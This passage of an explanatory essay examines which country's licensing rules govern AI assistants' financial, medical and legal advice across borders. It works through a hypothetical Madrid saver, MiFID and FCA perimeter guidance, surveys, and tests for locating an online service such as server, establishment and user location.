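# AI advice across borders: which country's rules apply, and when providers can choose

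## How AI advice crosses borders and why place matters

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money, health and the law. Most countries require a business to hold a licence to give certain kinds of advice on these subjects, and each country writes its licensing rules mainly with its own residents in mind. But the company that runs an AI assistant, the computers that produce the answer and the person who reads it are often in three different countries. Somebody then has to decide which country's rules govern the advice, and whether the company can change the result by moving its headquarters or servers, or by describing its service differently. Regulators of finance, medicine and personal data faced versions of this problem well before AI.

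Suppose a saver in Madrid has 40,000 euros in a deposit account. She asks an AI assistant, in Spanish, whether to move the money into a specific Luxembourg investment fund. A California company runs the assistant on servers in Ireland. The assistant says yes and gives its reasons, and she moves the money.

The saver is hypothetical, but more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). In the same document, OpenAI cautions that the service is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

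### Who stands behind the answer

In the simplest version of the case, the California company is both the model developer, because it trained the underlying AI model, and the provider, because it offers the service to users under its own name. Different companies can also hold these roles. If a Berlin firm builds a savings app on the California model and sells it in Spain, the Berlin firm is the provider for the app's customers, and the California company is only the developer, a supplier whose name the saver may never see. The servers are in Ireland and belong to a cloud host that may itself be American. The user is in Madrid. The fund has its own managers and its own supervisor in Luxembourg, none of whom took part in the conversation.

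Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain of this sort and ask who along it knows what. The developer knows the general weaknesses of its model but has little idea what people will use it for. The business in the middle, which they call the deployer, fits the model to a purpose, often with less technical skill than the developer has. The user knows her own circumstances and nothing about the model's known failures. Some risks arise only when the parts come together, so that no member of the chain could have seen them beforehand. (The vocabulary is treacherous here, since the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call the user.)

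Reed and colleagues have in mind regulated firms, such as banks, that buy AI from others, so at least one party in the chain holds a licence and answers to a regulator for the result. The Madrid saver went straight to a general-purpose assistant, so her chain may contain no licensed firm. Borders make this worse, because an investigator who wanted to know why the assistant recommended the fund might need the developer's test records from California, the server logs from Ireland and the Berlin firm's instructions to the model, and would have to request them under three legal systems.

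### Why states license advice

The usual economic argument starts from what a buyer can find out, and when. Llewellyn (1999), in *The Economic Rationale for Financial Regulation*, a paper for the UK's financial regulator of the time, borrows a distinction between three types of goods. Buyers can check the quality of some goods, such as groceries, before paying. They learn the quality of others, such as a restaurant meal, by consuming them. With credence goods, they learn the quality only long after the purchase and at some cost, if ever. Llewellyn places many financial products among the credence goods and adds that the value of a pension or a fund also depends on how its managers behave after the client has paid.

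If the Madrid saver's fund loses a tenth of its value in the second year, for example, she cannot easily tell whether the advice was poor or the market fell.

Complaints give a rough idea of how long such doubts take to surface. In *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame*, Honda (2025) measured the time between buying a product and complaining about it in 53,950 disputes between American clients and their brokers from 2000 to 2022. The average was 46.6 months, and about a tenth of clients took eight years or more. About 41 per cent of the complaints were denied, so the figures show when clients blamed their adviser, whether or not the adviser had done wrong. Honda also found shorter delays when markets were falling. He treats that result as preliminary, but it fits the suspicion that clients are slower to notice bad advice when markets are rising.

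Advisers may also have reasons to recommend the wrong thing. In their economics review *Financial Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) accept that many consumers struggle to evaluate complex products and could benefit considerably from advice. But they argue that conflicts of interest can make the advice harmful, especially to clients who are not wary enough.

George Benston, an American economist and Llewellyn's main opponent, did not accept that this adds up to a case for licensing. He held that there is nothing special about financial products, since plenty of unregulated goods are as complicated and some cost more. In his view, competition, reputation, disclosure and the courts protect the buyer of a fund as well as they protect anyone else, while regulation mostly shelters established firms from competitors. Llewellyn replies that going to court is slow, costly and uncertain, and that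 reputation disciplines a seller only if faults come to light reasonably soon. He adds that competition did not prevent the mis-selling of personal pensions in Britain. He also compares ten goods and services by the ordinary protections each one lacks, such as guarantees and the chance of a repeat purchase. Personal pensions come out worst, followed by medical services. The comparison is impressionistic, as Llewellyn acknowledges, but it suggests why both finance and medicine attract licensing.

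The argument about conflicts of interest applies only partly to an AI assistant, because a provider funded by flat subscriptions earns nothing extra when the saver buys the Luxembourg fund. That could change. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists referral arrangements and paid placement among the ways assistants may come to make money. The problem of judging quality applies in full, and may be harder than with a human adviser. People form their opinion of an assistant largely on tasks where mistakes show at once, such as a recipe or a letter, and may then extend the same trust to a fund recommendation, where mistakes do not show for years. If they do, reputation, the safeguard Benston relied on, is a poor guide to the quality of the financial advice.

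### What comes with a licence

In the European Union, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) makes direct investment advice a regulated activity, meaning that a business needs a licence to give it. A licensed adviser must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and capacity to bear losses, and may recommend only what suits the client. Lawyers call this the suitability duty. A supervisor can inspect the firm's files, fine it or withdraw its licence. A client with a grievance can usually take it to an ombudsman or a similar body without going to court.

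There is also a compensation scheme, but it covers less than people tend to think. EU law requires member states to cover at least 20,000 euros per investor, half of what the Madrid saver has at stake, when a failed firm cannot return money or securities. Losses from a poor choice of fund are not covered. Britain's scheme is more generous to victims of bad advice, but only if a firm within its scope gave the advice. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reported that about a third of the younger investors in one FCA survey wrongly expected that scheme or the ombudsman to compensate them for losses after following an AI tool.

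The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, warns in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025) that public AI tools are neither authorised nor supervised, have no obligation to act in the user's best interest, and may leave her without an ombudsman. It also notes that these tools can ask about her finances, objectives and tolerance for risk, which are much the same questions a licensed adviser has to ask. The Madrid saver could therefore go through what feels like a suitability assessment without anybody owing her the duty that normally comes with one. Euronews (2025) reported in October 2025 that, according to ESMA, no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give investment advice in the EU.

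A licence does not guarantee honesty. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, found that roughly one American adviser in fifteen has a history of serious misconduct, and one in six in certain regions and firms. But licensing is a large part of why anyone can count these advisers. Honda's disputes come from a public register on which American brokers must disclose complaints against themselves. An unlicensed provider has no such duty, so its bad recommendations may leave no public record.

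### Home state, host state and two kinds of power

When a licensed firm serves a client abroad, lawyers call the country where the firm has its seat and licence the home state, and the client's country the host state. A California company's home state is therefore the United States. If a Milan bank advises a client in Madrid, Italy is the home state and Spain is the host state. The Italian authorities know the bank, the Spanish authorities hear from the client, and EU law divides supervision between them.

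The Madrid saver's case has no such division. Assume the provider holds no licence to give investment advice anywhere, so no home supervisor oversees its advice. Ireland only hosts the servers. Luxembourg supervises the fund, but not what a Californian assistant tells a Spaniard about it. That leaves Spain, where the client lives and the loss would fall.

Whether Spain can act depends on whether one means its power to make rules or its power to enforce them, which international law treats differently. The classic statement of this distinction is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 ruling on a collision at sea between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. The court held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to people and events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without a rule or an agreement that permits it. Most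 lawyers now read that freedom more narrowly and look for a real link between the state and the conduct, such as harm to the state's residents.

Spain has that link, so it may require anyone who advises people in Spain on investments to hold a licence that is valid there, and it may fine a California company that does not. But it may not send inspectors into the company's California offices or seize its American bank account. For that it would need help from American authorities or courts, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines.

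The Spanish rule still has some force. A large provider with paying customers, staff or a subsidiary in Europe has something to lose there, and that alone is likely to make it obey. A small app with no European presence has much less to fear, even though it may run on the same model and is bound by the same rule on paper.

### What an assistant changes

Spaniards could take advice from abroad long before AI. They could read an American investment website or phone an adviser in Zurich, and regulators developed ways of dealing with both. An AI assistant combines features of the website and the adviser.

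A website can reach the whole world at almost no cost per reader, but it shows everyone much the same page, so a regulator can open that page and see what the saver saw. A telephone adviser deals with one client's circumstances, which requires someone who speaks her language and has time for the call. A firm that wants many Spanish clients must therefore hire staff to serve them, which tends to leave evidence that it is seeking them. An AI assistant tailors its answer to the saver in private, at very little cost per conversation. It replies in Spanish because she wrote in Spanish, and the provider needs no Spanish-speaking staff for this. An official who later types in the same question may well get a different answer.

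The assistant also moves between subjects. After asking about the fund, the saver can ask about the tax on her gains, a clause in her mother's will, and the side effects of a new heart drug. A Zurich adviser would have sent her elsewhere after the first question. In most countries, a different authority oversees each of these fields and has its own view of which advice needs a licence, so a single conversation can take the provider from one authority's field into another's.

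The low price is also the best thing about the service. Only 9 per cent of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, so for many people the realistic alternative to an assistant is no adviser at all. A rule that drove assistants out of a country would probably hurt people with modest savings most. But mistakes spread as easily as good answers. A poor human adviser harms his own clients, while biased outputs from a widely used model, Mills warns, can affect several countries at once, and no single regulator can deal with them alone.

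An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user as well as giving advice. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, using other software as needed, and can start transactions and make payments itself. Mills expects consumers to have such agents soon. So far, the large providers' own finance features do not carry out transactions. ChatGPT can read the balances, transactions and investments in a linked account but cannot change anything there, although OpenAI hopes to let users apply for a recommended credit card within the service. Keverenge (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, that Claude's equivalent cannot move or invest money.

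Both companies launched account linking for subscribers in the United States only. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from early use before expanding, and it did not mention foreign law. Whatever the motive, the launches show that a provider can choose to limit a feature to one country. The Madrid saver cannot link her bank account, but she can still ask about the fund in the ordinary chat.

An agent that could buy the fund for her would also place an order with a broker or fund company, which might be in yet another country with its own licensing rules. Because she places the order herself, the legal questions concern only her conversation with the assistant. The first is whether the assistant's "yes" is regulated advice, which ESMA's warning leaves to be decided case by case. If it is, the next is whether the company gave that advice in Madrid, in California or in the Irish data centre. If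 Spain's rules apply, the remaining question is who can enforce them.

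## When an AI's answer counts as regulated advice

The Madrid saver's assistant gave regulated advice only if its "yes" meets every part of MiFID's definition of investment advice, which is giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments. The definition covers advice given at the client's request as well as on the firm's initiative, so it doesn't matter that the saver raised the subject. A firm needs a licence if it gives such advice as a regular occupation or business on a professional basis.

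Britain copied an early version of the definition of "personal" into *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001*, which lists the financial activities for which a British firm needs a licence. A recommendation is personal if it urges an investor or potential investor to buy, sell, hold or take a similar step with a particular investment. It must also either present that step as suitable for her or be based on her circumstances. Recommendations made only to the public do not count.

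### The Madrid answer, part by part

Facts about a fund are not a recommendation, and the FCA's handbook gives worked examples of the difference. A firm whose website explains types of investment and lists funds without comment is giving information. If the firm ranks the funds by its own view of which are good value, it is expressing an opinion on the merits of buying them. The assistant told the saver to move her money and gave its reasons, so it clearly did more than give information.

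The recommendation must also concern a particular investment, and the saver named one. If she had asked only whether to move her savings from deposits into shares, the reply would probably have been generic advice, which needs no licence. In one FCA example, a firm can even warn customers that their portfolios are poorly diversified and do not suit their purposes without giving regulated advice, as long as it does not identify what to sell or what to buy instead. This distinction is a little odd, since the choice between deposits and shares usually matters more to a saver than the choice between two similar funds.

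It is unclear whether the assistant considered her circumstances, since it knew that she had 40,000 euros in a deposit account and perhaps not much else. The most detailed public guidance is again British, in the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*. It does not bind Spain's regulator, but it draws on a document from ESMA's predecessor, and the FCA aims to read "personal recommendation" consistently with the EU concept from which it came. Circumstances can be facts, such as income or marital status, or wishes, such as an appetite for risk. A firm that answers one narrow question at a customer's request, such as which tax-free savings product to choose, still makes a personal recommendation, even if it doesn't take a broad view of the client.

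If a firm has gathered information about a customer, in one interview or over a longer relationship, and she could reasonably assume that it was using this information, the FCA treats its recommendation as based on her circumstances even if the firm ignored them. AI assistants encourage that assumption because they hold long conversations, and some remember earlier ones. In a survey for Mills's review, between a fifth and a quarter of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded data or documents about themselves. A firm can also present an investment as suitable without believing that it is, so the provider's private opinion of the fund does not help it.

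The exception for recommendations made to the public covers newspapers, broadcasts and websites that anyone can read, so it does not fit AI chats well. The FCA explains that a website's output can still be a personal recommendation when the site tailors it to one customer and shows it to nobody else, as an AI chatbot generally does.

A disclaimer alone would not change this. In the FCA's view, a warning may keep a firm from accidentally presenting an investment as suitable, but is unlikely to work if the firm has also told the customer that the investment meets her needs. The FCA also considers a "legalistic" disclaimer unlikely to be enough. OpenAI's caution that ChatGPT does not replace professional advice is worth having, but a supervisor applying this guidance would look mainly at ChatGPT's actual answer.

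The provider's best argument on the business test is that its business is answering questions of every kind, and recommending funds is only a small part of that. But MiFID requires a regular business of giving advice, which need not be the firm's main business. A supermarket that also sells insurance is in the insurance business to that extent. The supermarket, however, decided to sell insurance, whereas the California company may never have decided to recommend funds to Spaniards, even though its assistant does so when they ask.

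### A wider net in Britain

If the saver lived in Manchester, British law would apply a broader test to the same provider. Article 53 of the 2001 order covers any advice to an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Only firms already authorised for some other regulated activity benefit from the requirement that the recommendation be personal. A licensed bank can therefore publish its own list of good-value funds without giving regulated advice, while an unlicensed company that published the same list in the course of selling funds would probably need a licence.

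Guidance and targeted support fall between information and full advice. Guidance explains or narrows the options without recommending one. Since April 2026, licensed firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support, which means suggesting a course of action to a group of consumers who share certain characteristics, without the full assessment that individual advice requires. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, and the FCA designed it for the many people who will never pay for an adviser.

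| What the Manchester saver is told | Category | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "This fund holds European shares and charges 0.9 per cent a year." | Information | No |
| "Money you may need within two years is usually safer in a deposit account." | Guidance | No |
| "People with savings like yours and no investments could consider this fund." | Targeted support | Yes |
| "Yes, you should move your money into this fund." | Advice | Yes |

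The examples are simplified, and context can move a sentence from one row to another. A conversation with an assistant can also move through all four rows in a minute. A saver who begins by asking what a fund is may next ask what people like her usually do, and then what she should do. A human adviser at a bank would know when to stop or pass her to a colleague with the right permission. A general-purpose assistant may have instructions to be careful but no regulatory permission whose limits mark where it should stop.

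### The FCA's position, and an objection

The FCA has concluded that such an assistant does not need a licence. Its perimeter report of March 2026, which lists the problems at the edge of its powers, states that consumers who use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice" because these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making". But an AI tool deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA lists this entry among issues outside its remit, not among those where it wants the law changed. It says its priority is to make sure consumers understand where the boundary lies.

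Gareth Fatchett argued in the trade magazine Professional Adviser in August 2026 that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". In the article, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he set out to test that conclusion by asking a selection of widely available AI models for discrete pieces of financial advice. He also conceded that there are "genuine legal complications".

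Fatchett judges the models by their answers, while the FCA looks at what their makers set them up to do. Fatchett's approach fits the wording of article 53 better, because the article concerns the advice and the person who receives it, not the purpose of the tool. Under the FCA's own guidance, the medium should make no difference, and its examples treat the output of an automated website as the firm's advice even though no employee wrote it. It would therefore be hard to argue that software cannot advise.

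Purpose matters more in the business test. An activity needs a licence in Britain only if someone carries it on by way of business, and for investment advice the law asks whether the person is in the business of giving it. The FCA's general guidance on that question lists continuity, commercial motive, scale, and the proportion that the activity bears to the firm's unregulated work. Mills notes that the regime can apply to anyone who carries on a regulated activity, whether a bank, a technology firm or a dentist. A dentist who once recommends a fund to a patient is not in the business of investment advice, but if he did it every day for thousands of patients, his dental work would be a weak defence. An AI provider can likewise point to its unregulated work, but scale does not help it, since Mills estimates that some 9 million UK adults already put financial questions to general-purpose AI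 apps.

British law also has an express purpose test, in an exclusion written for the press. Newspapers, periodicals and services of regularly updated news or information may give investment advice without a licence if their principal purpose, taken as a whole, is neither to give such advice nor to lead people into transactions. A provider could argue that a general-purpose assistant is a service of "regularly updated information". However, the FCA's perimeter entry does not rely on this exclusion, and a private reply to one reader's question is very different from a newspaper's share tips. Foreign firms may have a further exclusion, which depends largely on how the client came to them.

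So the FCA's position is defensible, though not on the ground it gives most prominently. The FCA itself warns that the Act and the orders made under it, not its guidance, determine the precise scope of the rules. A court might therefore disagree with the FCA, which would matter because giving regulated advice in Britain without authorisation is a criminal offence.

The distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools is also hard to apply in practice, because one product can be both. If OpenAI brought ChatGPT's account-linking finance feature to Britain, ChatGPT as a whole would still be general-purpose, but that description would fit the feature poorly.

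### What users think the rules are

The FCA's approach works only if people know whether an AI's answer counts as regulated advice. Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many do not.

Yonder Consulting ran the larger survey for Mills, questioning 5,026 UK adults with a bank account through an online panel between 21 and 29 April. It used quotas to match the population on age, income-related characteristics such as housing tenure, and other measures. Twenty-six per cent agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36 per cent disagreed. Among people who already used AI for financial services, 57 per cent agreed. Only 40 per cent of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to recourse if a general-purpose assistant's financial advice turned out badly. The rest thought they had some protection or did not know. The question was hypothetical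 for most respondents, since only about one in six used AI for their finances. But use was much higher for hard decisions, with about a third of those who had shopped around for shares, funds or similar investments in the previous year using AI to help.

In the smaller survey, on 24 July, the FCA questioned 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year, the people most likely to act on an assistant's answer. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44 per cent mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 38 per cent thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI tool told them. Almost three quarters knew that AI can be inaccurate, so the confusion is more about legal protection than about the technology.

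The 44 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because "AI-generated financial information" is a broad phrase. A respondent who had in mind a tool inside her bank's app would have been partly right to think that regulation applied, since under the FCA's distinction the correct answer depends on the tool. This may be the more worrying reading of the figure, because a consumer can know the rule and still have to work out what kind of product she is using.

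### The Mills Review and the review it asked for

Mills delivered his report to the FCA in July 2026. He finds the perimeter broadly sound because it applies to activities, not technologies, but thinks general-purpose assistants strain it. He sets out five stages of growing autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI that acts alone within limits. The boundary between advice and guidance is clear while the human does most of the work, but begins to blur when the AI recommends and the human decides, as happened in Madrid.

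According to Mills, a licensed firm that wants to help a customer choose a fund must either give full advice, with all its duties, or keep to targeted support, which has to address a group. A general-purpose assistant can use everything the customer has told it and address her alone. He calls this regulatory arbitrage. Licensed firms told him that the rules stop them from offering similar help, while AI platforms may have comparable influence without comparable obligations. This reverses the apparent aim of article 53, since on paper the law is stricter with unlicensed providers than with licensed ones. Australia seems to have the same problem. Mondaq's *Some stories of genies fable and funk* calls it ironic that a person can get unregulated output from a general AI model, while ostensibly the same service from a licensed firm is regulated.

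The evidence for this account comes largely from firms that would gain if their rivals had to carry the same costs. Mills reports that most of the licensed firms that responded were worried about a level playing field. He also reports that he had not seen technology firms trying to enter financial services as a core business. The AI providers did not design their assistants to avoid financial rules, so "arbitrage" overstates what they are doing at this stage. His stronger point is that if assistants start to earn money from referrals or paid placement, their providers could build up something close to a brokerage business outside the regulatory perimeter before anyone decides whether it belongs inside.

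The FCA has reported that licensed firms in the second group of its AI Live Testing scheme are trying out AI-enabled targeted support for investments. The Manchester saver may soon have to choose between a bank's assistant, which can only offer her suggestions designed for a group of similar customers, and a general-purpose one that will discuss her own case. If the bank's assistant serves her badly, she can complain to an ombudsman, but she would have no such recourse with the general-purpose one.

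Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose AI tools outside the perimeter within three to six months. The review would measure how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation, and whether the business test covers general-purpose tools at all. The FCA's position seems to rest on that second question, which Mills evidently regards as open. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Only the Treasury and Parliament can change the perimeter. Mills also mentions the Designated Activities Regime, a milder tool that lets the Treasury subject a specific activity to rules without requiring a full licence.

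Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a partial reply in a speech on 19 October 2026. She accepted that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026), but the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" (Professional Adviser, 2026). She asked AI providers for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers, though the FCA set no deadline. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she also said the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into existing work, but does not identify the seventh.

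As of early December the FCA appears not to have announced a perimeter review. Mills's six months end on 6 January 2027. The FCA may be doing the work under another name, but the speech suggests that it would rather explain the current perimeter than change it. Disclaimers have a modest role in that approach. They may correct the beliefs that the surveys found, and a saver who knows she cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman may take more care. But they give her no remedy, and under the FCA's handbook they do little to change the legal character of an answer that reads as a recommendation.

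### Purpose and output in other fields

Under American investment law, the test is instead how personal the communication is. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most people who advise on securities for pay to register, but excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept selling investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. The Court reasoned that Congress was concerned with advice tailored to a particular client, and that Lowe's newsletters gave everyone the same opinions. The saver's answer is neither general nor regular, and it responds to her own question, which weakens any argument that the assistant is a publication because anyone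 can use it. On this test, even a careful answer to one person's question may need a registered adviser, though the provider could still argue that it is not in the business of advising.

Medical device law depends on a product's intended purpose. In the European Union, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical use such as diagnosis, and the main evidence of that intention is the manufacturer's own labels, instructions and advertising. General-purpose software is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it. American law also starts from intended use, but the Food and Drug Administration can consider the circumstances as well as what the company says. This focus on purpose makes sense because device regulators assess a product before it goes on sale and need to know what it is for, whereas a licence to advise governs a continuing service. A general-purpose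 assistant can therefore discuss the saver's heart drug in some detail without becoming a medical device, provided the company does not market it for that purpose.

Illinois tried to close the equivalent gap in psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The fine is up to 10,000 dollars for each violation. The law defines therapy by its function, as a service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. A product's label can still matter, however, because the law exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.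 The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the maker of the mental health app Earkick had stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". Some other apps blocked users in states with such bans.

Texas reached a similar compromise for legal advice. In 1999 a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people draw up wills and contracts, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature promptly exempted software that conspicuously states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. The disclaimer worked in Texas because the legislature had written it into law. A case in Illinois may now provide a test for AI assistants. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging among other things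 that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled.

What a company says about its product matters in each of these fields except American investment law, where the character of the communication matters more. That gives providers a way to avoid a licensing rule without moving an office or a server to another country. Suppose the California company and the Berlin firm used the same model and both told the Manchester saver to buy the same fund. On the FCA's reading, the Berlin firm would probably need a licence because it had built an app for savers, and the California company would not.

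## Where an AI acts: five ways to assign a place

If the assistant's "yes" to the Madrid saver was regulated advice, the California company needed a licence for it somewhere. A licensing rule normally covers only business done in the country that made it, so Spain's rule applies if the company gave the advice in Spain. MiFID refers to services provided within a member state's territory, but it does not define where an online service takes place. Tax, medicine and consumer law have had the same gap, and lawmakers have filled it with five tests: where the server is, where the provider is based, where the user is, where the effects occur, and which country the provider was trying to reach. For the Madrid saver, these tests give three different countries.

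### The server

A server test places a service wherever the machine that delivers it stands. The best-known version comes from tax. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, which usually means a fixed place of business. When online shops appeared, governments had to decide whether a computer could count as one. Around 2000, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose model treaty many others copy, concluded that a server can, even if no employees work there, because it is equipment with a physical location. It also concluded that a website cannot be a place of business, because it is only software and data.

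For a server to count as a permanent establishment under the OECD's conditions, the company must have it at its own disposal, so paying a hosting firm for server space is not enough. The server must stay in one place long enough to count as fixed. It must also do a core part of the company's business, such as concluding sales and taking payment; displaying advertisements alone does not count. Britain disagreed from the start and told the OECD that a server alone could not be a permanent establishment for an online retailer.

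A server test would assign the Madrid saver's case to Ireland, even though the client, money and adviser are not there. Irish officials would have little reason to care about the advice, and the provider could change the result by renting servers in another country without the saver noticing.

The test fails when inference, the computing that produces each answer, moves between data centres during a conversation. A model generally keeps no memory of a chat between messages, so the app resends the earlier conversation each time, and the provider can route each message to whichever data centre has spare capacity. The saver's first question might go to Dublin, her question about fees to Finland and her last one to Iowa. Three countries' rules would then govern one piece of advice, although neither she nor anyone at the company had done anything differently. The tax rule works better with such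 movement because tax officials look back over a long period to see where a business had a lasting presence. A rule about advice has to identify the country for a single conversation, preferably before it starts.

Servers still matter for enforcement because the country where they are located can seize them, however strong or weak its claim to make rules about the conversation.

### The provider's establishment

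A company's establishment is the place from which it actually runs its business for an indefinite period. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which covers most online services in the Union, technical equipment alone does not make an establishment, so a provider is not established in Ireland just because it rents machines there. The directive requires each member state to ensure that online providers established on its territory follow its national rules.

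The clearest recent application is *Case C-115/24* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a dental treatment sold under the brand DrSmile. Patients in Austria saw a local dentist, who took their medical history and scanned their jaws. A German clinic held the contract with the patient and provided its part of the care remotely. The Austrian dental chamber asked the Austrian courts to stop the dentist from helping foreign companies that lacked Austrian authorisation. The CJEU held that telemedicine must follow the law of the state where its provider is established. German law therefore governed the clinic's remote care, and the Austrian rules in dispute did not apply to it. The dentist's work in her own practice remained under Austrian law.

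The Court relied mainly on the EU's 2011 directive on patients' rights. The directive's general rule is that healthcare takes place where the patient receives it, but a further sentence treats telemedicine as provided where the provider is established. The Court read this sentence as a narrow exception, covering only care given entirely at a distance through information and communications technology. It also refused to ask whether the remote or the in-person part of the treatment predominated, because each act of care is separate and requires its own professional skills. The E-Commerce Directive led to the same result, since it also covers rules on qualifications and authorisations.

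The ruling applies only partly to AI. The 2011 directive defines healthcare as a service by health professionals, so an assistant's answer about the saver's heart drug is probably not telemedicine unless a doctor takes responsibility for it. The E-Commerce Directive is not limited to health professionals. If the Berlin firm sold a health chatbot across the EU, it could plausibly argue that German rules on who may give such advice also applied when it advised Spanish users. The California company could not make this argument, because the directive benefits only providers established in a member state.

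Banking has an older version of the test. Under EU banking law in the 1990s, a bank had to notify its home supervisor before first carrying on its activities "within the territory of another Member State". To explain when this happened, the European Commission considered the customer's residence, the bank's establishment, the place of signing and who took the initiative in *Freedom to provide services and the interest of the general good* (1997), but found that none suited every banking service. It settled on the place of the "characteristic performance", meaning the essential supply for which the customer pays. A bank that sent staff abroad to provide this supply had to notify. A bank that sent someone to survey a house before granting a loan did not, and neither did a bank whose customer travelled to its branch. Advertising made no difference. Banking over the internet needed no notification,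 because the Commission did not regard the bank as active in the customer's territory.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to an assistant. The saver pays for answers, but one could locate the supply of an automated answer at the company's offices or at the data centre. *Potential impediments to the cross-border provision of banking and payment services* (2019), a report by the EU's banking authority (EBA), pointed to a lack of common, clear criteria for locating services, particularly digital ones. The EBA asked the Commission to update its 1997 text.

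The Commission could take a relaxed view in 1997 because a bank that skipped the notification still had a licence and a supervisor in its home state, under rules that all member states shared. The Madrid saver does not have that protection, because an establishment test would place the advice in the United States. American law on investment advisers does cover advisers based there whose clients live abroad, but she would have to persuade a regulator in Washington to act on a loss in Madrid. In banking, the EU is moving away from the establishment test for firms from outside the Union. CMS's *CRD6* explains that, from 11 January 2027, these firms will generally need a branch in the EU to provide core banking services there.

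The test fails if the saver uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Suppose she runs a small one offline on her own laptop, and it recommends the same Luxembourg fund. The developer, perhaps in Paris or Beijing, published the model but does not know she exists. There is no provider, so there is no establishment to find. The server test points to Spain, but the saver is the only person operating a server there, so she would be advising herself.

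### The user's location

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors, and the general rule is that medicine takes place where the patient is at the time. A doctor in Boston who sees a patient in Miami by video normally needs Florida's permission. This can apply even when a patient on holiday calls their regular doctor, although some states make exceptions. Doctors who want to treat patients in many states need many licences, but interstate compacts reduce this burden.

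A state can even prosecute a doctor who treats a patient there from another state. In 2005 John McKay, a student in California, ordered an antidepressant online by filling in a questionnaire. Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Colorado, approved the prescription without seeing or speaking to him, and McKay later killed himself. California charged Hageseth with practising medicine there without a licence. He objected that he had done everything in Colorado, but in 2007 a Californian appeal court allowed the prosecution to go ahead. He eventually pleaded no contest.

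A case about a very similar business model is now before the CJEU. heise online's *Diagnosis via click* describes a German platform whose users fill in a questionnaire about conditions such as hair loss, acne or erectile dysfunction. Doctors in Ireland diagnose them from the answers and may issue a prescription, without any call. A German association sued the platform under a law that restricts advertising for remote treatment. The higher regional court in Munich found that German professional standards require a personal consultation for erectile dysfunction, and that it did not matter whether the doctors had followed Irish law. According to Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026), Germany's highest civil court asked the CJEU on 26 March 2026 whether the freedom to provide services rules out such a law.

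The question concerns advertising, so the answer need not change the DrSmile ruling. But if Germany can legally stop a platform from telling Germans about Irish doctors, the doctors' right to treat them under Irish law will be much less useful.

Under the user test, an AI advising the saver at home in Madrid acts in Spain. If she asks about the fund while travelling in Japan, the AI acts in Japan or Spain, depending on whether "where the user is" means her current location or her residence. A rule on investment advice ought to use her residence, because her money, her taxes and any loss remain in Spain, and Japan has almost no stake in her savings.

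Suppose, though, that she catches a cold in Tokyo and asks whether to take the tablets she packed. Japan prohibits some common cold medicines because they contain too much pseudoephedrine. A Spanish pharmacist's standard answer could be wrong there, and if she became seriously ill, she would need to know how to reach a Japanese hospital. For this question, physical presence matters more than residence. She might ask both questions in the same conversation.

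### The place of the effect

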